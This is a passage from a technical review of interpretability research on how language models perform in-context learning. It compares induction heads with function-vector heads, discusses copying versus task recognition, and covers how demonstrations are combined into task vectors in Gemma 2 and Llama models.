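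Literal copying can't produce "light" after "dark →", so the proposal needed a looser kind of matching. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads, having seen A\* followed by B\*, respond to a token similar to A\* by promoting one similar to B\*. Such a head might match "dark" with "hot" and promote something like "cold". That would favour another adjective, but a further step would have to select "light".

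"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, and as correlational for large ones. It measures in-context learning in the broad sense, as the drop in loss (the negative log probability of the token that actually comes next) between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This measure doesn't separate copying from inferring a new task, since a repeated surname lowers the later loss just as a newly inferred task would.

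### Which heads few-shot tasks depend on

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads. They used both this measure, which they call the token-loss difference, and few-shot accuracy, the share of queries a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. Their 12 models range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

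They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The function-vector score is the head's average effect in restoring right answers to prompts with shuffled labels. They took the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The function-vector heads tended to be slightly deeper in the network. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head had a higher function-vector score than 90–95% of all heads.

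This correlation complicates ablation, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that act as function-vector heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's first round of ablations, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads but less than removing function-vector heads.

They then repeated the ablations, but when they removed induction heads, they kept any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and when they removed function-vector heads, they kept any head in the top 2% by induction score. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this meant keeping about 20 heads each time. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads, with ten demonstrations in each prompt.

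With exclusion, ablating induction heads in models of more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model their effects were similar. Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from small models, so model size may explain part of the disagreement.

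Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure more important. Ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads on the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Both papers can therefore be right about what they measured. Induction heads help a good deal in predicting later text from earlier text, but much less in answering with an antonym or a capital city.

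The way heads are selected favours function-vector heads in this comparison. Researchers choose them by their effect on right answers in few-shot prompts, but choose induction heads by an attention pattern on random tokens. We should expect heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks to matter on others. Keeping the test tasks separate reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because 11 of the 19 test tasks come from the same collection as the selection tasks. The finding that induction heads matter little once the overlap is excluded doesn't depend on this advantage in the same way.

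Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads as the Pythia models trained. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, while no head changed in the opposite direction.

They offer two explanations, both labelled as conjectures. The first is that a model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, and some induction heads then develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. This conflicts with the ablations, in which removing function-vector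 heads without notable induction scores did serious damage. Their idea that function-vector heads carry out a more abstract computation is also speculative.

### Training models to copy more, or less

Ablation removes heads from a finished model, so it can't show whether the model needed to learn copying first. Two research groups changed the training instead.

To encourage copying, Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice, either in the same order or reversed. The snippets were frequent at first and gradually faded out during training. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation, whether or not their training included snippets.

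In the two smaller sizes, the added snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but few-shot results hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on 19 tasks of the kind Todd and colleagues used. However, this model also had earlier and stronger induction heads than the models trained with snippets, so the smaller models provide the clearest evidence that more induction doesn't improve few-shot performance.

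Sabry and Belz also found that induction heads still mattered. In the models trained on ordinary text, ablating the strongest induction heads in each layer lowered the average score on the 19 tasks by 15–23% of its original value, far more than ablating random heads did. This does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz do not describe sparing heads with high function-vector scores, and some of their tasks involve copying an item from a list in the prompt.

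Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead discouraged copying. Their method, HAPAX, excludes a token from the training loss if an induction head could have predicted it because the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. They compared a one-billion-parameter HAPAX model with an ordinary model trained on the same text.

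HAPAX reduced copying. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying. After 5,000 steps, copying accuracy was 93.5% with random exclusion, 93.7% with ordinary training and 13.3% with HAPAX.

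Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model must produce its own answer, such as naming a capital. Some of these tasks have few possible outputs, so the right answer often appears in the demonstrations by chance. They therefore ran each task again using only demonstrations whose outputs differed from the query's correct answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, answer kept out of prompt | HAPAX | HAPAX, answer kept out of prompt |
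|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 12.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |

The ordinary model lost about a quarter of its accuracy when it could not copy the answer, and nearly all of its accuracy on the three sentence-level tasks. Benchmarks that don't account for copying overstate how well a model infers tasks. When the answer could not be copied, the HAPAX model did at least as well as the ordinary one on most tasks, and it learned to infer tasks at about the same point in training. It also developed function-vector heads, and its performance on the tasks depended on them.

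HAPAX's lead may be partly an artefact, because its training seems to have made it less likely to repeat text, which helps in a test where every output shown is wrong for the query. The accuracies are also low, and the main result comes from one training run per method, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The safest conclusion is that a model can learn these tasks with much less copying ability than usual. The stepping-stone conjecture therefore looks weaker, at least in the form that requires many strong induction heads. A little induction might still be necessary, since HAPAX did not eliminate it.

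### Copying a meaning

Some tasks fall between copying and computing. A model that translates the French word "chat" as "cat" outputs a token that is not in the prompt but has the same meaning as a word that is.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy meanings. They searched for these heads using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may read as "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" is the next token, a head that copies one token at a time should make "w" more probable. A head that already makes "ax" more probable, one token early, is probably carrying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. These heads attend to the last token of a word, where models tend to gather its meaning, while token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied.

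The researchers gave four models a list of ten words followed by a second list, which the models had to complete with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the words in the first. In Llama 2 7B, ablating concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but left copying intact. Ablating token heads destroyed the ability to copy nonsense but left tasks that depend on meaning largely unharmed. With 32 token heads ablated, models began to paraphrase when asked to repeat a text. For example, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. The pattern was similar in OLMo 2 7B but less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

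Feucht and colleagues then compared concept heads with function-vector heads by patching their outputs from one translation prompt to another:

- Concept-head outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child", patched into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, made the model answer with the Chinese word for "child".
- Function-vector-head outputs from a French-to-English prompt, patched into a German-to-Russian prompt, made the model translate the original German word into English.

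Concept heads therefore determine which meaning the model expresses, and function-vector heads determine what it does with that meaning. The separation isn't perfect, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also has the highest function-vector score. But it shows that classifying a whole answer as either copied or computed is unhelpful, because one answer can involve both. In translation, the model copies a meaning and infers the output language from the demonstrations. With antonyms, the model would still have to find the opposite of "dark" after copying its meaning.

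### Recognising a task from training

A model that doesn't copy its answer may still be using a task it learned in training. Xie and colleagues give a Bayesian account of how this could work, in which the model weighs candidate tasks by how well they fit the prompt. Their example is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Biographies in the training text typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such texts well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from, and it can use the same ability to infer what a list of demonstrations has in common.

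Let θ\* be the task that the prompt demonstrates and θ a competing one. After n demonstrations, their relative weight is

weight(θ) / weight(θ\*) = [p(θ) / p(θ\*)] · exp(n · r_n(θ))

Here p(θ) and p(θ\*) are the weights before the prompt, and r_n(θ) is the log of the ratio of the prompt's probability under θ to its probability under θ\*, divided by the number of demonstrations. If θ predicts the prompt worse than θ\* does, r_n(θ) is negative and the relative weight of θ shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. With r_n(θ) = −0.69, each demonstration halves that weight, and ten reduce it to about a thousandth.

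The proof is harder because prompts don't read like ordinary text. A prompt can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but a biography would hardly ever do that and would go on to an occupation instead. Xie and colleagues show that the model can still infer the right task if each demonstration provides more information about it than is lost through the unnatural transitions between demonstrations.

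The proof also assumes that θ\* is one of the tasks behind the training text, so it applies only to recognition. A task outside that family has no weight for the demonstrations to increase, and the theorem doesn't predict what a model would do with it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes the same basic view that a model learns a space of concepts in pretraining and prompts then evoke them.

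Recognising a known task would explain why random labels do so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, since even wrong labels can indicate a familiar task. Xie and colleagues also prove that longer demonstrations reduce errors when the candidate tasks are hard to tell apart, so the inputs themselves provide information about the task.

However, recognition can't be the whole explanation, because models can also learn mappings to arbitrary labels that don't name the task. False sums are an especially clear test because "4+3=7" and "4+3=8" have the same input and format, and the possible outputs are numbers in both. If the model's answer changes, it has used the pairing of inputs with outputs.

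### Separate heads for labels and mappings

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for different attention heads responsible for recognition and learning. They define the terms more narrowly than the Bayesian account does. Task recognition means identifying the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while task learning means working out which inputs go with which label.

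Each label corresponds to a direction in the model's activations that makes the label more probable. A head has a high recognition score if its output lies largely along the directions of the labels in the prompt, whichever label is correct. It has a high learning score if the part of its output along those directions favours the correct label over the others.

Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Normally, almost all the model's answers were labels from the prompt. Ablating the recognition heads reduced that share to about 20%. With the learning heads ablated instead, the model still mostly answered with one of the labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

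Two changes to the prompts support the division. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, ablating the learning heads made hardly any difference, presumably because there was no mapping left to learn. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", ablating the learning heads hurt performance as much as usual. Nothing in the meaning of "0" connects it to a bad review, so the model must have learned that connection from the demonstrations, although it could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

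Yang and colleagues found that induction heads mostly belong with the recognition heads, and that ablating them greatly reduces accuracy. (They cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt report little or no overlap among the top heads.) The large drop in accuracy makes sense for classification, where the right label is normally somewhere in the prompt. A head that promotes every label that followed an earlier "Sentiment:" narrows the choice to two words, but doesn't help choose between them.

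Injecting vectors built from recognition heads raised zero-shot classification accuracy to roughly the level that demonstrations give, while vectors built from learning heads helped less. A vector that improves classification may therefore do little more than supply the list of permitted labels. Vectors from learning heads worked better for writing a film review with a given sentiment, a task with no such list.

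### A task vector that identifies a known task

Researchers can't list every task in a language model's training text, so they can rarely be sure that a given task appeared there. A small artificial setting avoids this problem. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain in the study had ten states and its own table of these probabilities, and each counted as one task. The researchers chose the number of chains, K, in the training data.

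A model can predict the next state in two ways. It can count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which of the K training chains it is seeing and use the stored probabilities for that chain. The second method needs less of the sequence but fails on new chains.

A simplified example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose there are two known chains. In the first, state A leads to B with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.2. In the sequence so far, A has led to B five times out of ten. Counting gives a probability of 0.5 that B comes next. For recognition, the evidence favours the second chain by (0.2 × 0.8)⁵ to (0.9 × 0.1)⁵, or about 18 to 1. Weighting the two chains accordingly gives

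0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24

The pair of weights, 0.95 and 0.05, is the posterior: the probability of each known task given the evidence.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. The recognition circuit turns every pair of neighbouring states into a vector, λ, and averages these vectors:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_(i−1), s_i)

A later layer combines the average with the current state to predict the next one. The researchers call φ_n a task vector, though it comes from the output of an attention layer and not from the whole residual stream. When they replaced one chain's φ_n with another's, the model predicted according to the second chain's probabilities. Over training, φ_n came to contain nearly all the information needed to identify the chain. A linear analysis found that it represents the posterior over known chains and does not directly encode how often one state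 followed another. In the example, it would represent something like a 95% probability of the second chain, not that one state followed another five times out of ten.

The circuit for new chains is an induction head, which attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state and averages them. Here the copying mechanism handles unfamiliar tasks and the task vector only identifies familiar ones, the reverse of what the language-model results suggest. Weighted copying can solve a new chain in this setting because every possible next state has usually appeared in the sequence, but it would not solve a new word relation whose answer is absent from the prompt.

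The number of training chains determined which circuit the models ended up using. With fewer than about 94 chains, they learned to recognise the chains they had trained on. With more, they first learned to handle new chains, but up to an estimated 7,000 chains, they switched to recognition if training went on long enough. Language models learn from far more varied data, and nobody knows where they would fall on such a scale.

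A vector that transfers a task is therefore no evidence that the model learned the task from the prompt, because patching worked well in a circuit that could not handle any new chain. It also doesn't show that the model failed to learn it, since Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified version of the averaging circuit can generalise to new chains under certain designs.

### A rule that is probably not stored

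The false sums come closest to a test of learning in real language models. Ye, Jia and Ren gave six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, up to 32 sums whose answers were all one too high. The numbers ranged up to 999, and the right answer to the final sum never appeared among the earlier answers. All six models learned the rule to some extent and improved as they saw more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight demonstrations.

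In Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced how the extra one gets into the answer. They compared runs on false sums with runs on the corresponding true sums, patching activations from one into the other along particular connections. Their results suggest the following sequence:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have already prepared the answer 2.
2. The next token is 3. Heads that attend to the preceding position register the difference there.
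3. At the final "=", a group of later heads attends to the earlier answers and adds the "+1" to the residual stream.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

Ye and colleagues call the heads in the third step function induction heads because they resemble ordinary induction heads, but retrieve an operation to apply to a different number instead of a token. With 16 demonstrations, the model got 86% of the false sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these heads with the same heads' outputs on true sums, accuracy dropped to 0%, and the model gave the true sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

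Each head contributes only part of the operation. The researchers added the heads' outputs to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. For an input x, one head mainly promoted x + 1, another suppressed x, and another promoted all digits above x. Nine heads together produced a clean "+1". In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified all come before layer 20. The usual method of finding function-vector heads can evidently miss heads that carry an inferred rule.

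It is less certain that the rule was new to the model. Ye and colleagues think false sums of this kind are absent or very rare in training data, which is plausible, but they did not search the data. The parts of the rule are certainly familiar, since any language model has learned addition and counting. A defender of the Bayesian account could say that the known tasks include combinations of known steps, and that the model has recognised one of these combinations. On that view, learning a task and recognising it differ mainly in how many combinations the model can reach.

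Ye and colleagues' further tests give some idea of that range. The same six heads helped Gemma 2 to add two, to shift the letters of multiple-choice answers, and to encode letters with a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. They also contributed to addition in base 8, where the model did much worse. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, not 41, because a column carries over at eight. Gemma 2 saw 32 correct examples before each query. When the base-8 answer was the same as the ordinary one, it was right in 93 of 100 cases. When only the last digit had to change, it was right in 14, and when both digits had to change, in 16. It had learned to adjust answers by two, but mostly not when to do so. These results suggest that the model cannot learn every simple rule from examples.

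### How far "computed rather than copied" is established

When a right answer appears nowhere in the prompt, the model has not copied it token by token. The HAPAX results show that it is worth checking for this kind of copying. There is also fairly strong evidence, from both ablation and altered training, that models of 1 to 7 billion parameters rely mainly on something other than induction heads for few-shot tasks. The evidence is weaker for classification, where the labels are in the prompt and much of the task is making those labels more likely.

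A model that computes an answer rather than copying it may only have recognised a familiar task and applied it, and no experiment here rules that out for antonyms, capitals and translations. The evidence that models build a rule from the demonstrations comes from arbitrary labels and shifted sums, where the new part is small and builds on something the model already knows. Ye and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues up to 34 billion. The much larger models of 2026 may be able to learn rules such as base-8 addition from a prompt, but success alone would not show whether they had learned the rule there or recognised it from training.

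## How separate examples combine into one task representation

Whether a model recognises a task or learns it, it must combine evidence from several demonstrations into the activation at a single token, which produces the answer. Todd and colleagues' function vectors are averages over 100 prompts, so they don't show how the demonstrations in one prompt combine. Since 2025, researchers have traced this process in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Each demonstration produces its own signal about the task, information passes from earlier demonstrations to later ones, and attention heads add the signals together at the last token. The addition is close to linear, but each demonstration's weight depends on the rest of the prompt.

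### From the first demonstration to the last token

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how task information moves through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. Their prompts have a tab between each input and its output, and a line break between demonstrations. Each prompt ends with the query and a tab, which serves the same purpose as the last arrow in "hot → cold, up → down, dark →".

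An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key at each earlier position, and retrieves the values from the positions that match. This query vector is different from the query, which is the prompt's last input. To cut the link from one position to a later one, the researchers replaced the keys and values that the later position receives from the earlier one with those from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head at once.

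They started with the simplest route that could work, which has three kinds of link:

- from each input to its own output
- from each output to the final separator
- from the query to the final separator

On this route, the demonstrations stay separate until the end. The researchers then added links between demonstrations for tasks that needed them. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations.

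| Task | Full model | Demonstrations kept separate | With added links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | none added |
| Past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalisation | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Models can nearly manage copying and past tenses by processing each demonstration separately, but naming capital cities and capitalising words require links between demonstrations. For most tasks, it was enough to link each input to the next input and each output to the next output, but capitalisation needed links from each output to all later outputs. The same links recovered at least 90% of full accuracy in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Size alone doesn't remove the need for links between demonstrations, since the 9B model scored only 0.16 on capitalisation without them.

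The links between demonstrations matter mostly in the lower half of the network, while the links to the final separator matter mostly in the middle and upper layers. Function-vector heads largely belong to this later stage, where they carry information from the outputs to the final separator. The model thus encodes each pair, adjusts that encoding using earlier pairs, and then gathers the results at the final separator.

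### What passes along the links

Bakalova and colleagues tested what a link carries by replacing its contents with activations from edited prompts. Accuracy did not fall when the links from the outputs to the final separator carried activations from prompts with other valid demonstrations of the same task, so these links carry information about the task rather than the particular words.

In four of the five tasks, accuracy collapsed when the replacement prompts had the right kinds of words in the wrong pairs, such as "France → London". But when the task was matching athletes to sports, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy. There, it evidently infers the task from the kinds of input and output and makes little use of the pairing. This helps explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels often do little harm.

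The links between demonstrations usually carry coarser information. Links between inputs indicate the kind of input, such as countries, and links between outputs indicate the kind of output, such as cities. In the capitalisation task, links between outputs also carried some information about the task itself when the prompt had only three demonstrations. Without the information about kinds, the model often copied instead.

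The heads that gather the results don't seem to look for demonstrations similar to the query. Theories of in-context learning in simplified transformers often assume that they do. In a common version, where inputs are vectors and outputs are numbers, the prediction is

ŷ = η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

where x_q is the query, η is a constant and the product x_i · x_q is large when the two inputs are similar. An induction head also depends on a match between the current token and earlier ones. If Gemma 2 worked this way, attention computed for other words should lead it to the wrong demonstrations. Yet Bakalova and colleagues could replace either the keys or the query vectors with those from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed.

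### "Put → put" beside "buy → bought"

Ambiguous demonstrations are a harder test because their separate signals conflict. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts with seven demonstrations like "put → put", which also fits copying, and only three like "buy → bought". The full model still got 95% right. When they kept the demonstrations separate, accuracy was 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, and in most of the errors the model copied the query. Adding links between neighbouring demonstrations raised accuracy to 68%, and a wider set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to 90%.

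The links could help in two ways. The clear demonstrations might cause the ambiguous ones around them to represent the past tense, or the clear demonstrations might themselves change so that they override the ambiguous ones. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced what the final separator received from one group of demonstrations. The replacements came from prompts in which the demonstrations were all ambiguous or all clear. Without any replacement, accuracy was 0.90.

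| Demonstrations replaced | Taken from all-ambiguous prompts | Taken from all-clear prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Clear | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Replacing the ambiguous demonstrations made little difference, so the model doesn't rely on them to identify the task. A clear demonstration from an all-clear prompt was a poor substitute for one processed among ambiguous demonstrations (0.46), even though both show the same task. The model must therefore represent "buy → bought" differently when "put → put" is nearby.

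Because this experiment replaced keys and values together, the change could affect how much attention the clear demonstrations receive, what information they supply, or both.

### Adding up the demonstrations

Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They began by defining a function vector for a single prompt p:

v(p) = Σ_(a in H) a(p)

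Here a(p) is the output of an attention head at the final separator, and H is the set of function-vector heads, 20 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B. The quality of such a vector was measured as the best accuracy the model reached when the vector was injected into zero-shot prompts at a range of layers and strengths.

To isolate the contribution of demonstration i, they masked attention so that the final separator could receive information only from that demonstration and the query. The sum of the same heads' outputs is then the sub-vector v_i. They tested whether the sub-vectors add up to the full vector,

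v(p) ≈ Σ_i w_i v_i(p)

by choosing the weights w_i that minimise

Σ_p ‖v(p) − Σ_i w_i v_i(p)‖²

plus a penalty that discourages large weights. All prompts in a batch share the same weights. With five demonstrations, the fit can therefore adjust only five numbers to match many vectors, each with 2,304 components in Gemma 2 2B.

The fitted vectors closely matched the actual ones. In Gemma 2 2B, with three or five demonstrations, the mean cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.925 on every task, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Mean R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875. In a talk about the work, Wang and colleagues reported that injecting the fitted vectors recovered at least 97% of the accuracy that injecting the actual ones gave. In their paper, they describe the recovery only as "most" of the effect, or "substantial" when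 the links between demonstrations are cut.

The design of attention heads does not guarantee that their outputs add up, even though each output is a weighted sum. The attention weights come from a nonlinear calculation over the whole prompt, so masking out all but one demonstration could have changed them differently for every prompt. A single set of weights for adding the outputs would then have fitted the batch badly.

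Two control tests measured how much of the fit comes from the particular demonstrations. When the researchers shuffled the sub-vectors' components and flipped some of their signs, the cosine similarity fell to nearly zero. When they instead used intact sub-vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80–0.85 and R² 0.70–0.80. Most of the fit therefore reflects what all prompts for a task have in common, and only the rest depends on the specific demonstrations.

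The evidence is weaker for longer prompts. With 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma 2 models, R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. The fitted vectors gave between 82% and 112% of the accuracy of the actual ones. The lower R² values are no better than those of the mismatched sub-vectors in the main control test. (A related conjecture, in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), is that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations and so acts as one blended demonstration.)

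### How much each demonstration counts

The fitted weights change considerably when information can pass between demonstrations. The table lists the weights in the order of the demonstrations, for five-demonstration prompts in Gemma 2 2B. In the ambiguous tasks, the second and fourth demonstrations are unambiguous.

| Task | Links between demonstrations cut | Links intact |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 |
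| Past tense, ambiguous | 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50, −0.01 |
| Capitalisation, ambiguous | 0.14, 0.30, 0.18, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.51, 0.00, 0.48, −0.09 |

Later demonstrations tend to count more when the links are cut. In the ambiguous past-tense task, the last demonstration then has the highest weight even though it is uninformative. Restoring the links reduces its weight to about zero, raises the combined weight of the two clear demonstrations from 0.52 to 0.89, and lowers that of the three ambiguous ones from 0.61 to 0.26.

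The function-vector heads' attention shifts in the same way. In ambiguous past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of which are clear, the clear ones receive 61% of these heads' attention when the links between demonstrations are intact and 32% when they are cut. An equal share would be 30%, so the preference for clear demonstrations in this setting depends mostly on information that passes between demonstrations.

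Part of the preference doesn't depend on that information. With the links cut, Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear demonstrations in other prompts, and the preference disappeared. Replacing the keys of the clear demonstrations with keys from ambiguous ones had a similar effect. Evidently, a clear demonstration's key matches the final query vector better even when the model has processed that demonstration in isolation.

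When every demonstration is clear, the links spread attention more evenly. In capital-city prompts with ten demonstrations, they moved the average position of attention from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that an even spread would give. This corrects a bias towards recent demonstrations. When only some demonstrations are useful, the links concentrate attention on those instead.

### Where attention goes and what it carries

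More attention to the clear demonstrations should improve the function vector, but the links might also improve the information that each demonstration supplies. Queries and keys determine where attention goes, and values determine what it carries. Wang and colleagues therefore took the queries and keys from a run with the links either cut (0) or intact (1), and did the same independently for the values. If F(QK, V) is the accuracy of the resulting function vector, the contributions are

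φ_QK = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

φ_V = ½[F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

φ_QK and φ_V are Shapley values, which average the gain in accuracy from each change over both orders of making the two changes. Suppose that accuracy is 0.30 with neither change, 0.50 with only the queries and keys changed, 0.35 with only the values changed, and 0.60 with both. Then φ_QK is 0.225 and φ_V is 0.075, which sum to the total gain of 0.30.

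The researchers calculated both for every combination of model, task, number of demonstrations and layout, and counted contributions of at least 0.05.

| Contribution of at least 0.05 | Ambiguous prompts (180 combinations) | Unambiguous prompts (90 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 93 | 25 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |

In ambiguous prompts, the links help mainly by directing attention. Their effect on values is less consistent and sometimes makes the function vector worse. This could explain the 0.46 in Bakalova and colleagues' experiment, because clear demonstrations taken from a prompt with no ambiguous ones may lack the keys needed to draw attention away from ambiguous neighbours.

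The query vector at the final separator could reflect the demonstrations, the query or both. To see which directs attention, Wang and colleagues replaced this vector with one from an edited prompt. Some edited prompts kept the query but used demonstrations from an unrelated task, while others changed only the query. In one ambiguous task they presented, accuracy was 0.52 with the original vector, 0.39 with the query changed and 0.19 with the demonstrations changed.

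In most ambiguous tasks, changing the demonstrations did more harm than changing the query. Changing the demonstrations moved attention from clear demonstrations to ambiguous ones, whereas changing the query mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations. The exception was capitalisation (where "Jupiter → Jupiter" is ambiguous and "indigo → Indigo" is clear), in which changing the query did more harm. This exception counts against the simpler explanation that changing the demonstrations does more harm only because it alters more text. Unambiguous tasks showed no common pattern, as the query mattered more for capital cities and the demonstrations mattered more for past tenses.

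A final query vector that indicates roughly the right subject, but not the exact task, may be enough to direct attention to the useful demonstrations, whose values then specify the task. In an exploratory test on Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues computed the query vector from prompts that repeated each input, repeated each output or reversed each pair. For most tasks, the resulting function vectors were about as accurate as when the query vector came from the original demonstrations.

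### Why the sum can be linear and still depend on context

A simplified attention head, with one key and one value for each demonstration, shows how both findings can be true. Its output is

Σ_i α_i u_i, with α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where u_i is what demonstration i supplies and s_i measures how well its key matches the final query vector. The output is a plain sum once the attention weights α_i are known. But each weight depends on all the matches, and each match depends on keys that the model computed in the light of earlier demonstrations.

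Suppose that a prompt contains "let → let", "put → put" and "make → made". The first two demonstrations are ambiguous, so suppose that each contributes half a unit of "copy" and half a unit of "past tense", while the third contributes a full unit of "past tense". A linear sum of the three contributions with equal weights is 1/3 "copy" and 2/3 "past tense". If the third demonstration instead has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the sum is 0.1 "copy" and 0.9 "past tense".

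Without "make → made", the other two demonstrations would each have a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Subtracting a demonstration's term from the sum therefore doesn't give the same result as removing the demonstration from the prompt, which makes it harder to tell how much it contributed to the answer.

The shared weights in Wang and colleagues' fit are consistent with this. In the fits for ambiguous tasks, the clear demonstrations were always in the same positions, so one weight per position could capture the preference for them. The same weights would not work for a prompt with the clear demonstrations in other positions.

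The sub-vectors are not independent pieces of evidence. When the links between demonstrations are intact, the mask limits only what the final separator receives, and the fourth demonstration has already taken in information from the first three. Its sub-vector may therefore include some of their influence. The linear sum describes only how the heads combine the information accumulated at each demonstration. Wang and colleagues leave open the possibility of nonlinear interactions both in how that information accumulates and in how later layers use the result.

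### What more demonstrations add

If the model averages separate signals, its estimate of the task should depend less on the choice of demonstrations as their number grows. Tang, Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 8B (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026). For eight relations, such as a country's official language, they recorded the activation after one, two, four or ten demonstrations, using 50 different sets of each size, and subtracted the activation for the query alone. The results varied widely across sets of one demonstration and much less across sets of four, and the variation changed less from four to ten.

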